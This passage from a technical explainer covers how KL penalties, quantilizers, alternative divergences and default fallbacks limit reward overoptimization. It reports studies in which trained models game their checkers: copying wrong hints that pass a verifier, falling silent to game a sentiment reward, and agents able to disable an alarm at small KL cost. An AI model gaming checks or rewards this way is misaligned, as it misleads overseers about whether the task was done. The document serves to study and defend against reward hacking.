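2. Since r(x) equals β × ln(exp(r(x)/β)), this is the same as −β times the average of ln( π(x) / [π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)] ).
3. The products in square brackets don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy, π*. The objective is then β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).
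4. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

In full,

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The policy that maximizes score minus the KL penalty is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its score. If one answer scores higher than another by β, the penalty's coefficient, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e, or about 2.7.

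Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. With β at 0.1, a reward 0.14 higher than another answer's counts as evidence of about four to one. This reading explains why the trained model stays fluent and varied, since it inherits those properties from the prior. But if the reward model overrates an answer, the error counts as evidence like any other.

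### The three-output example with a KL penalty

In Gans's example, the proxy gives its highest score to a bad third answer, which the default produces 2% of the time. Here is what the formula gives for several values of β:

| β | Chance of the bad answer | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the default) | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
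| 0.035 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The best KL penalty weight, β, is about 0.035. Below about 0.008, the trained model does worse than the default. As with best-of-n sampling and quantilizers, the true value falls while the proxy score still rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

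The best quantilizer did slightly better here, with a true value of 0.88. It multiplies the probability of every answer it fully includes by the same factor, whereas the KL solution multiplies the bad answer's probability by a larger factor because that answer has the top score.

### How a KL budget treats rare disasters

The difference matters more for rare disasters, such as the one in the earlier example. The reference policy causes that disaster once in a million answers, and a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand. The KL divergence of that quantilizer from the reference policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

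Now suppose a trained policy may be anywhere within the same 4.6 nats. If it causes the disaster with probability P and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its divergence is

P × ln(P / 0.000001) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P) / 0.999999)

This reaches 4.6 when P is about 0.38. So a policy at the same KL distance could cause the disaster 38% of the time, about 3,800 times the quantilizer's limit. This is possible because KL distance uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and making something a million times likelier adds only 13.8 to that logarithm.

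Training reaches this worst case only if the proxy gives the disaster a high score. If the other answers all have the same score, the disaster has to score about 13.3 × β higher than they do to reach a probability of 38%. If it scores the same or lower, training doesn't make it more likely. The quantilizer's worst case also requires a high score for the disaster, but once the disaster is in the top 1%, a higher score makes no difference.

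A fixed β can itself cap the density ratio when the scores have a limited range. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the formula can't raise any answer's density ratio above exp(1/β), which is about 100 when β is 0.22 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the scores have no upper limit, there is no such cap, which is a particular problem when their errors have heavy tails.

A KL limit does control average errors to some extent. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers how much the proxy overrates a policy's answers on average. If the errors on individual answers all lie within a range of width M, moving away from the reference policy can change this average by at most

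M × √(KL / 2)

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound limits the change in a quantity's average to a tenth of the quantity's range. At 2 nats or more, the bound is uninformative, because an average can't change by more than the whole range anyway.

The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. In one of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. A policy that moves 0.28 nats toward the first output lowers the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy that moves only 0.013 nats toward the second output raises it from 0.33 to 0.40.

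### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the classic measurements. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

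The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers fitted the first curve to results for n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

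The curves also imply that, past the peak, the gold score eventually falls back to its starting level. For best-of-n, this happens at four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it happens at about 7.4 times, if the curve holds that far out. But reinforcement learning also used much more KL to get the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

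Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no higher gold scores. In these experiments the gold score depended on the distance from the reference policy, but not on whether a penalty or early stopping had kept that distance small. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and their algorithm, PPO, already discourages large changes from one step to the next.

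The experiments also can't show what happens when human judges approve answers that people wouldn't want on reflection, because the gold model stands in for those judges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

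### How far to go with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

Each part of the formula comes from a separate limit. If the true rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution, no policy within K nats of it can improve the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. At 4.6 nats, that is about 3 standard deviations, so a KL limit restricts the good that training can do as well as the harm. The other limit comes from the comparison data, because a developer can't reliably pick the best of more answers than the data can distinguish.

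Once the KL divergence K exceeds ln M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data, further optimization can't extract any more information from the data and may exploit the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with ln M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the sensible budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score. But a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. They tested best-of-n and an approximation of the exact KL solution, but did not train any policies.

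### Where the proxy's errors matter most

Two proxies can be equally accurate on average yet have very different effects, because the reweighting favors the answers with the highest scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the KL-penalized policy's win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than a random one from the reference policy. The table applies their formula to a proxy that ranks some answers in exactly the wrong order. The default's win rate is 50%.

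| What the proxy gets wrong | KL = 1.3 | KL = 2.9 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Order of the worst tenth | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Order of the best tenth | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Order of everything except the best tenth | 64% | 97% | 100% |

Errors in ranking the worst answers don't lower the win rate. At a KL divergence of 2.9 nats, even a proxy that misranks all but the best tenth of answers does nearly as well as a perfect one. If the errors are in the best tenth, the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows.

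The win rate falls only to 90% because the answers that this proxy ranks first still come from the best tenth. If the proxy reversed the best half, the win rate would end at 50%, no better than the default's. It would end below the default's only if the proxy gave top scores to answers that are worse than a typical one, as in Gans's example.

A reference policy rarely produces excellent answers, so its samples provide poor data for learning to rank such answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare strong answers from other models and turn the differences into grading criteria. Models trained on criteria from several varied pairs of excellent answers beat a fixed opponent on 34.4% of medical questions, compared with 21.7% for models trained on criteria written from the question alone. The refined criteria also reduced overoptimization in longer training runs. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the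 criteria and judged the contests, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences.

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing a proxy: training the model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. The comparison uses five invented outputs and simple formulas instead of real models. The default's average true value is 0.31. Of the two proxies, one overrates two rare outputs and the other overrates the most common output.

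| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a KL penalty | Rises to 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, ends at 0.10 | Falls to 0.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt | Ends at 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

The methods stop at different amounts of optimization, so the table doesn't rank them by safety. It does show that where the proxy is wrong matters more than which method is used. With the second proxy, every method does worse than the default, and a strong KL penalty only slows the decline. Checking the proxy's correlation with true value under the default would reveal this problem in advance, since the correlation is −0.43, but it would miss the problem with the first proxy, whose correlation is 0.93.

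A one-line instruction can change a model's behavior a great deal, so limiting edits to a prompt may not keep the model close to its original behavior the way a KL penalty does. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, one revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

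### Automatically checked rewards

For mathematics and coding, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is now a standard way to train models to reason.

If passing answers earn a reward of 1 and failing answers earn 0, the KL-penalized solution multiplies the reference probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty weight, and then rescales. As β approaches zero, the probability of a failing answer goes to zero, and the passing answers keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman (2026) calls this limit the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The filtered model is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the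 reference policy's pass rate. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely.

Many recipes since 2025 nevertheless weaken the penalty or drop it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, mostly sets β to zero and cites earlier work that did the same. The penalty remains typical in RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers presumably worry less about this when a checker compares outputs with a known right answer.

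The other argument for dropping the KL penalty, as Dymetman reports, is that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. If the trained model differs from its reference policy by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats over a 200-token answer but 100 nats over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. With β at 0.01, the penalty on the longer answer would be 1, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. Training is meant to make the model reason at much greater length than before, and this partly conflicts with keeping it close to the reference policy.

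Without the penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same reward, whether it produces many different correct solutions or repeats a single one. Models trained this way often lose variety. They become more accurate on a single try, but with many tries at each problem, they sometimes solve fewer problems than the model they started from.

A small penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a real model may be unable to match the filtered model exactly. In Dymetman's five-answer example, one policy passes 93% of the time and closely resembles the filtered model, while another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the objective.

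### When the checker makes mistakes

Checkers also accept some wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 8% of the time and a wrong answer that passes (a "hack") 2% of the time. The filtered model then gives correct answers 80% of the time and hacks 20% of the time, so both are ten times as common as before. A pass/fail checker can't score a hack above a correct answer, so the ideal solution avoids the kind of overoptimization in Gans's example.

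*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, 2026) uses this result as a baseline for actual training. At the exact solution, hacks make up the same share of accepted answers as in the original model, but in practice that share drifts. Li varied how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer, and hacking ended higher when more of them did. Whether it ended above the original model's rate depended on the size of the training steps.

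Reinforcement learning can make a model drift very far from where it started. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) taught a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the checker by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were failures. If reinforcement learning had preserved that balance, about half of the accepted answers would have been correct. Instead, after reinforcement learning, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time.

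One reason is that a change to the model's weights affects its answers to many prompts at once. Copying a hint works for every prompt, so each success strengthens the habit on all of them. The starting share of hacks also matters. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

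A KL penalty can slow this drift, but it doesn't distinguish hacks from correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't be used to distinguish them either. Suppose the hacks and the correct answers were swapped in a second world. The checker accepts both kinds in both worlds, so the records are identical, and any rule that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct answers in the other. This rules out a guaranteed way to separate the two from the record alone, but a developer who already knows that the hints are wrong can still do better.

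The missing information has to come from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for correctness and adjusted the training to make the audited hacks less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. The model was correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This was an easy case, because one hack accounted for the problem and the audits were always right.

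Other developers add a reward model or a second language model that checks whether an answer fulfills the request's intent. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computation throughout training. Developers can also repair the checker, and Li's results suggest starting with the mistakes that the model repeats across many prompts. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

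## When the reference policy does not keep the system safe

A KL penalty protects people only if policies near the reference policy are safe. Those policies may be unsafe if the proxy has extreme errors, if the reference is an imperfect copy of the person it imitates, if KL divergence does not measure the changes that matter, or if the reference already behaves badly.

### Extreme errors in the proxy

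*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL limit may do nothing to restrain a proxy whose scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit reaches the target.

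Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error. Under the reference policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so it averages 1.5. For some chosen threshold t, a new policy raises the probability that the error exceeds t from 1/t³ to 1/t^0.8 and otherwise acts as before.

| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error, reference | Chance of a larger error, new policy | Average error, new policy | KL divergence |
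|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 5.2 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.063% | 11.0 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.0016% | 25.3 | 0.0005 |

As the threshold t rises, the average proxy score grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The average true value doesn't change, because the policy selects only for errors. The score can grow while the divergence shrinks because the errors grow in proportion to t, but the KL divergence added by making a rare event more likely depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio.

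With a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. If scores are normally distributed, 0.012 nats can raise the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, with light tails, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference, but it does not show that training would find them. In the table's second row, the reference produces the relevant errors one time in a trillion, so a model that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never produce one by chance. Developers can also rule out the problem by using a score with an upper limit, such as a pass/fail check, but this has a drawback when real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that capped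 rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text with an extreme score, and the highest they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write that text. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be about 0.02 higher.

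Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models may have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is because real errors aren't independent of true value. In their example, true values are normal with an SD of 1, and the proxy measures an answer perfectly unless its true value is within 1 of the average, in which case it adds a random error with an SD of 2. The error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail, but the very highest scores nearly always go to middling answers with large positive errors. As the system selects harder for high scores, the average true value of the answers it picks levels off at about 1.

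One proposed remedy is to penalize large density ratios more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio. They prove that for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits the gain in proxy score, although it doesn't guarantee that the true value improves.

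The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tails heavier by raising the scores to a power of up to 10, which preserves their ranking. With a KL penalty, ratings from a second, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, they rose and leveled off. But the researchers kept the penalty weight β at 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from using a stronger penalty rather than a better kind.

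Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe a recent attack that searches directly for token sequences and finds nonsense text with abnormally high scores. So the earlier search, which found nothing extreme, may have been too weak to show whether real reward models have dangerous tails.

### Imitating a person in unfamiliar situations

The reference policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and a new policy can be close to that model but far from the people. Suppose a technician never disables a certain alarm, but a model of the technician gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The model is an excellent imitation, since the KL divergence of the technician from the model is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that disables the alarm half the time would have a divergence of just 2.8 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from the technician.

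Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap is unavoidable for a careful imitator in new situations. They study an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. Each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves its initial weight. The imitator then predicts the person's next action by averaging the hypotheses, giving more weight to those that fit the record. The argument runs as follows:

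1. Take any hypothesis that fits the person's record. It has a twin that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
2. Describing the event and the reward takes extra program length. If it takes 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two hypotheses predict the same actions, so no amount of data can reduce the twin's relative weight.
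4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the twin's behavior a probability of about one in a million. An agent can switch to that behavior for a one-time cost of about 14 nats, however long it then continues.

Ruling this out would require a KL limit below 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. That is very tight, since a single long chain of reasoning can use much more. More training data helps, because fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe limit rises extremely slowly.

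No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and the untuned model wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment model scored how positive those replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The untuned model was also the reference policy, and the agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

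The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a silent teacher could fit many such exchanges into a conversation. Most of the KL divergence from the untuned model came in the first few turns. Once the conversation had a pattern of silence, the untuned model also predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it picked the untuned model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

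A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was farther from human behavior than from the reference policy that models it. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as common, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. A low average KL divergence per token therefore doesn't rule out a complete change in behavior.

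The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because a conversation with a student isn't an unprecedented event and the sentiment reward was crude. It does show that when the reference policy is a real language model, a system can adopt a simple, unhelpful habit with little penalty.

Cohen and colleagues' proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Here is an example with three hypotheses about the technician:

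| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Call a colleague | 30% | 38% | 35% | 34.3% | 30% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any description in the set gives it. These probabilities add up to only 90%, and in the remaining 10% of cases the imitator asks a person for help. An agent with a KL limit around the average of the descriptions could disable the alarm often. An agent with a KL limit around the pessimistic imitator can't disable it at all, because the imitator gives that action zero probability, which would make the KL divergence infinite. If the set includes the true description of the technician, any policy within a given KL distance of the pessimistic imitator is also within that distance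 of the technician.

The imitator requests help less often as it learns, but nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for language models. A handful of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### Which distance to limit

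A policy can also stay close to the reference in each decision and still reach very different states, as in the example of the dam. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this in a simulation of insulin dosing. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy usually gave slightly less than the reference did, and the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies visit each combination of state and action, instead of comparing their choices in each state.

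They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. The earlier example, where a disaster became a thousand times more likely at a KL divergence of only 0.006, has a chi-squared divergence of about 1. In the second row of the table on heavy tails, it is about 400,000.

Their theory starts with a definition. A proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference gets. They then prove that, for any policy that never does anything the reference never does,

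true gain / SD of true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / SD of proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, both standard deviations are measured under it, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certainly better than the reference.

The bound works well in Gans's three-output example, where the reference averages 0.743 and r is 0.88. For the 0.5-quantilizer, the bound guarantees an average true value of at least 0.834, and the actual value is 0.88. For a policy that always gives the bad third answer, the chi-squared divergence is 49 and the guarantee drops to 0.37, just below the actual value of 0.40.

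The weakness is that the developer has to know r. The recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it is zero when the correlation is perfect. In the three-output example, a developer whose sample missed the rare third answer would measure a correlation of exactly 1 and conclude that no penalty was needed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better). For the chatbot, which gives a single answer to each prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states.

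| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
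| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty always did worse than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the automated cars learned to block highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

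For glucose, including visited states in the penalty mattered much more than the choice of divergence. A KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, nearly as good as the chi-squared version, while a chi-squared penalty on actions alone scored −74.8. For the chatbot, chi-squared was also only slightly better than KL. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to rely on the theory or guess.

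Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the guarantee is weaker than necessary. They find the worst true reward function consistent with a given correlation and train the policy to score well under it. In the three-output example, their formula gives the 0.5-quantilizer a guarantee of 0.875 instead of 0.834. They report better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. Their method still needs a value for the correlation, so the problem of unseen answers remains.

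### When no penalty is the right strength

Sometimes the good policy is too far from the reference for any penalty to help. Suppose the good policy gains 5 points of proxy reward at a distance of 2, and a hack gains 20 points at a distance of 3. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2.5, but it beats the hack only if the penalty is above 15.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four small gridworlds. In each one, they trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy that used the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty strength would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. They tried KL and chi-squared penalties on visited states and two ways of making the policies random, which gave 16 combinations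 of gridworld, penalty and randomization method, with ten training runs for each. In nine of the combinations, no penalty strength worked in any run.

One of the gridworlds was a version of the tomato-watering task, in which Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty had worked very well with a different reference policy. So the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of penalty. The test is rather strict because it compares only three policies, and training with a penalty might have produced a fourth that was safe and still better than the reference.

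Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent simulates further training with and without it. It scores both results by its current estimate of the reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across seven simple tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. But it needs initial data without any hacks, and it won't block a hack that the agent's reward estimate already favors.

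### Flaws in the reference policy itself

A pretrained model has learned from a great many people, some of whom make mistakes, insult others or write insecure code. The pessimistic imitator wouldn't fix this. Its guarantee covers only what the people it imitates never do, and some of the people who write on the internet do commit fraud. (Feeds have a similar problem, since the accounts that users found through X's ranking still shaped their chronological feeds.)

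A fault that is already common in the reference policy can become much more common without producing a large distance from that policy, whichever measure is used. Suppose the reference writes insecure code 20% of the time, and the reward model scores such code slightly higher because it is shorter. If training triples the rate to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.38 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 1. A quantilizer with q at one third would allow the same increase.

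Penalties also make common faults harder to remove. If the reference accepts a user's false claim 90% of the time, a policy that never does so has a KL divergence from the reference of at least 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least 9. For a fault that occurs 99% of the time, the minimums are 4.6 nats and 99. The chi-squared penalty prevents rare disasters better than the KL penalty, but for the same reason it makes common faults harder to correct through training.

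Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has a related gap, because a policy that is exactly as harmful as its reference doesn't count as hacking. A reference that is only mediocre also limits improvement. In the pandemic simulation, even the best of their penalties achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The usual step of first training on good example answers reduces these problems, but it leaves any fault that the examples don't address.

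Another approach is to improve the proxy so that the policy can safely move farther from the reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some evidence that repair can work. With an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those without one. After the researchers retrained the reward model to give lower scores where it might be overrating answers, the policies did better without the penalty.

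## Falling back to a default during operation

Quantilizers and KL penalties restrict a system before it acts. A developer can instead give the system more freedom and switch to a default when something goes wrong. This requires a trigger that detects the problem, a default that works from whatever state the system has reached, and enough time for the default to take effect.

Suppose a learned controller runs an insulin pump, and the default is the patient's usual fixed dose. If the controller has already given too much insulin, falling back to the usual dose will add to the excess. Insulin also keeps acting for hours, so a fallback triggered only when the patient's glucose is dangerously low may come too late, even if it shuts the pump off completely.

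### Copying the default where data are scarce

A system can make the switch separately for each decision. In SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), the trigger is a lack of data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, designed it for a learner that has a fixed record of what happened under an existing policy and can't try anything new. The existing policy is the default. In each state, the learner does the following:

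1. Count how often each action appears in the record.
2. Give every action whose count is below a threshold exactly the probability it has under the default.
3. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.

Their example has four actions in one state:

| Action | Estimated value | Default | Enough data? | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
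| A | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| D | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

An ordinary learner would always choose D, whose high estimate may come from one or two lucky tries. SPIBB leaves D's probability at 20% and only moves B's 40% to C, which raises the average estimated value from 2.6 to 3.0. The relaxed version can make a rarely tried action less likely than under the default, but never more likely.

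Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the strict version falls short of the default by no more than

(4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement

N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed.

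The guarantee is very weak at practical thresholds. One test uses a grid of 25 squares with four moves and a γ of 0.95. With a threshold of 10 and 95% confidence, the first term is about 181, which rules out nothing because the total reward is at most 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each action in each state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data requirements of such guarantees as substantial, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) is one attempt to reduce them.

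The better evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments. On the grid, the default scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the test 100,000 times with new data. Ordinary learning beat the default on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large datasets, because the default had tried some actions only once or twice. The relaxed version of SPIBB beat the default even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs. Another method, which guarded against every plausible error in its estimates, did worse than ordinary learning. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

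In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary learning did worse than the default on average, while SPIBB did better. But when Laroche and colleagues tried a poor default on other test problems, ordinary learning was better on average and safer than SPIBB. With little data, SPIBB copied too much of a policy that was easy to improve on.

The count can reveal that the learner's estimates are noisy, but not that its target is wrong. If the reward is clicks, a clickbait post with a million observations easily passes the threshold.

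A system can also apply the fallback to whole policies. *SNPL* (2025) tests candidate policies against several measures at once, including "guardrail" measures that the developer wants to protect. If no candidate passes with enough confidence, it returns the default. This helps with a wrong target only if someone included a measure of what the target leaves out.

### Spending a budget on experiments

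A system that learns while operating has to try things, and some of them will be worse than the default. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to test new content for its website but can never afford to be more than 10% behind the revenue its current site would have earned. In general, the requirement at every moment is

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the default would have earned so far

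and for Zonlex α is 0.1. This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked.

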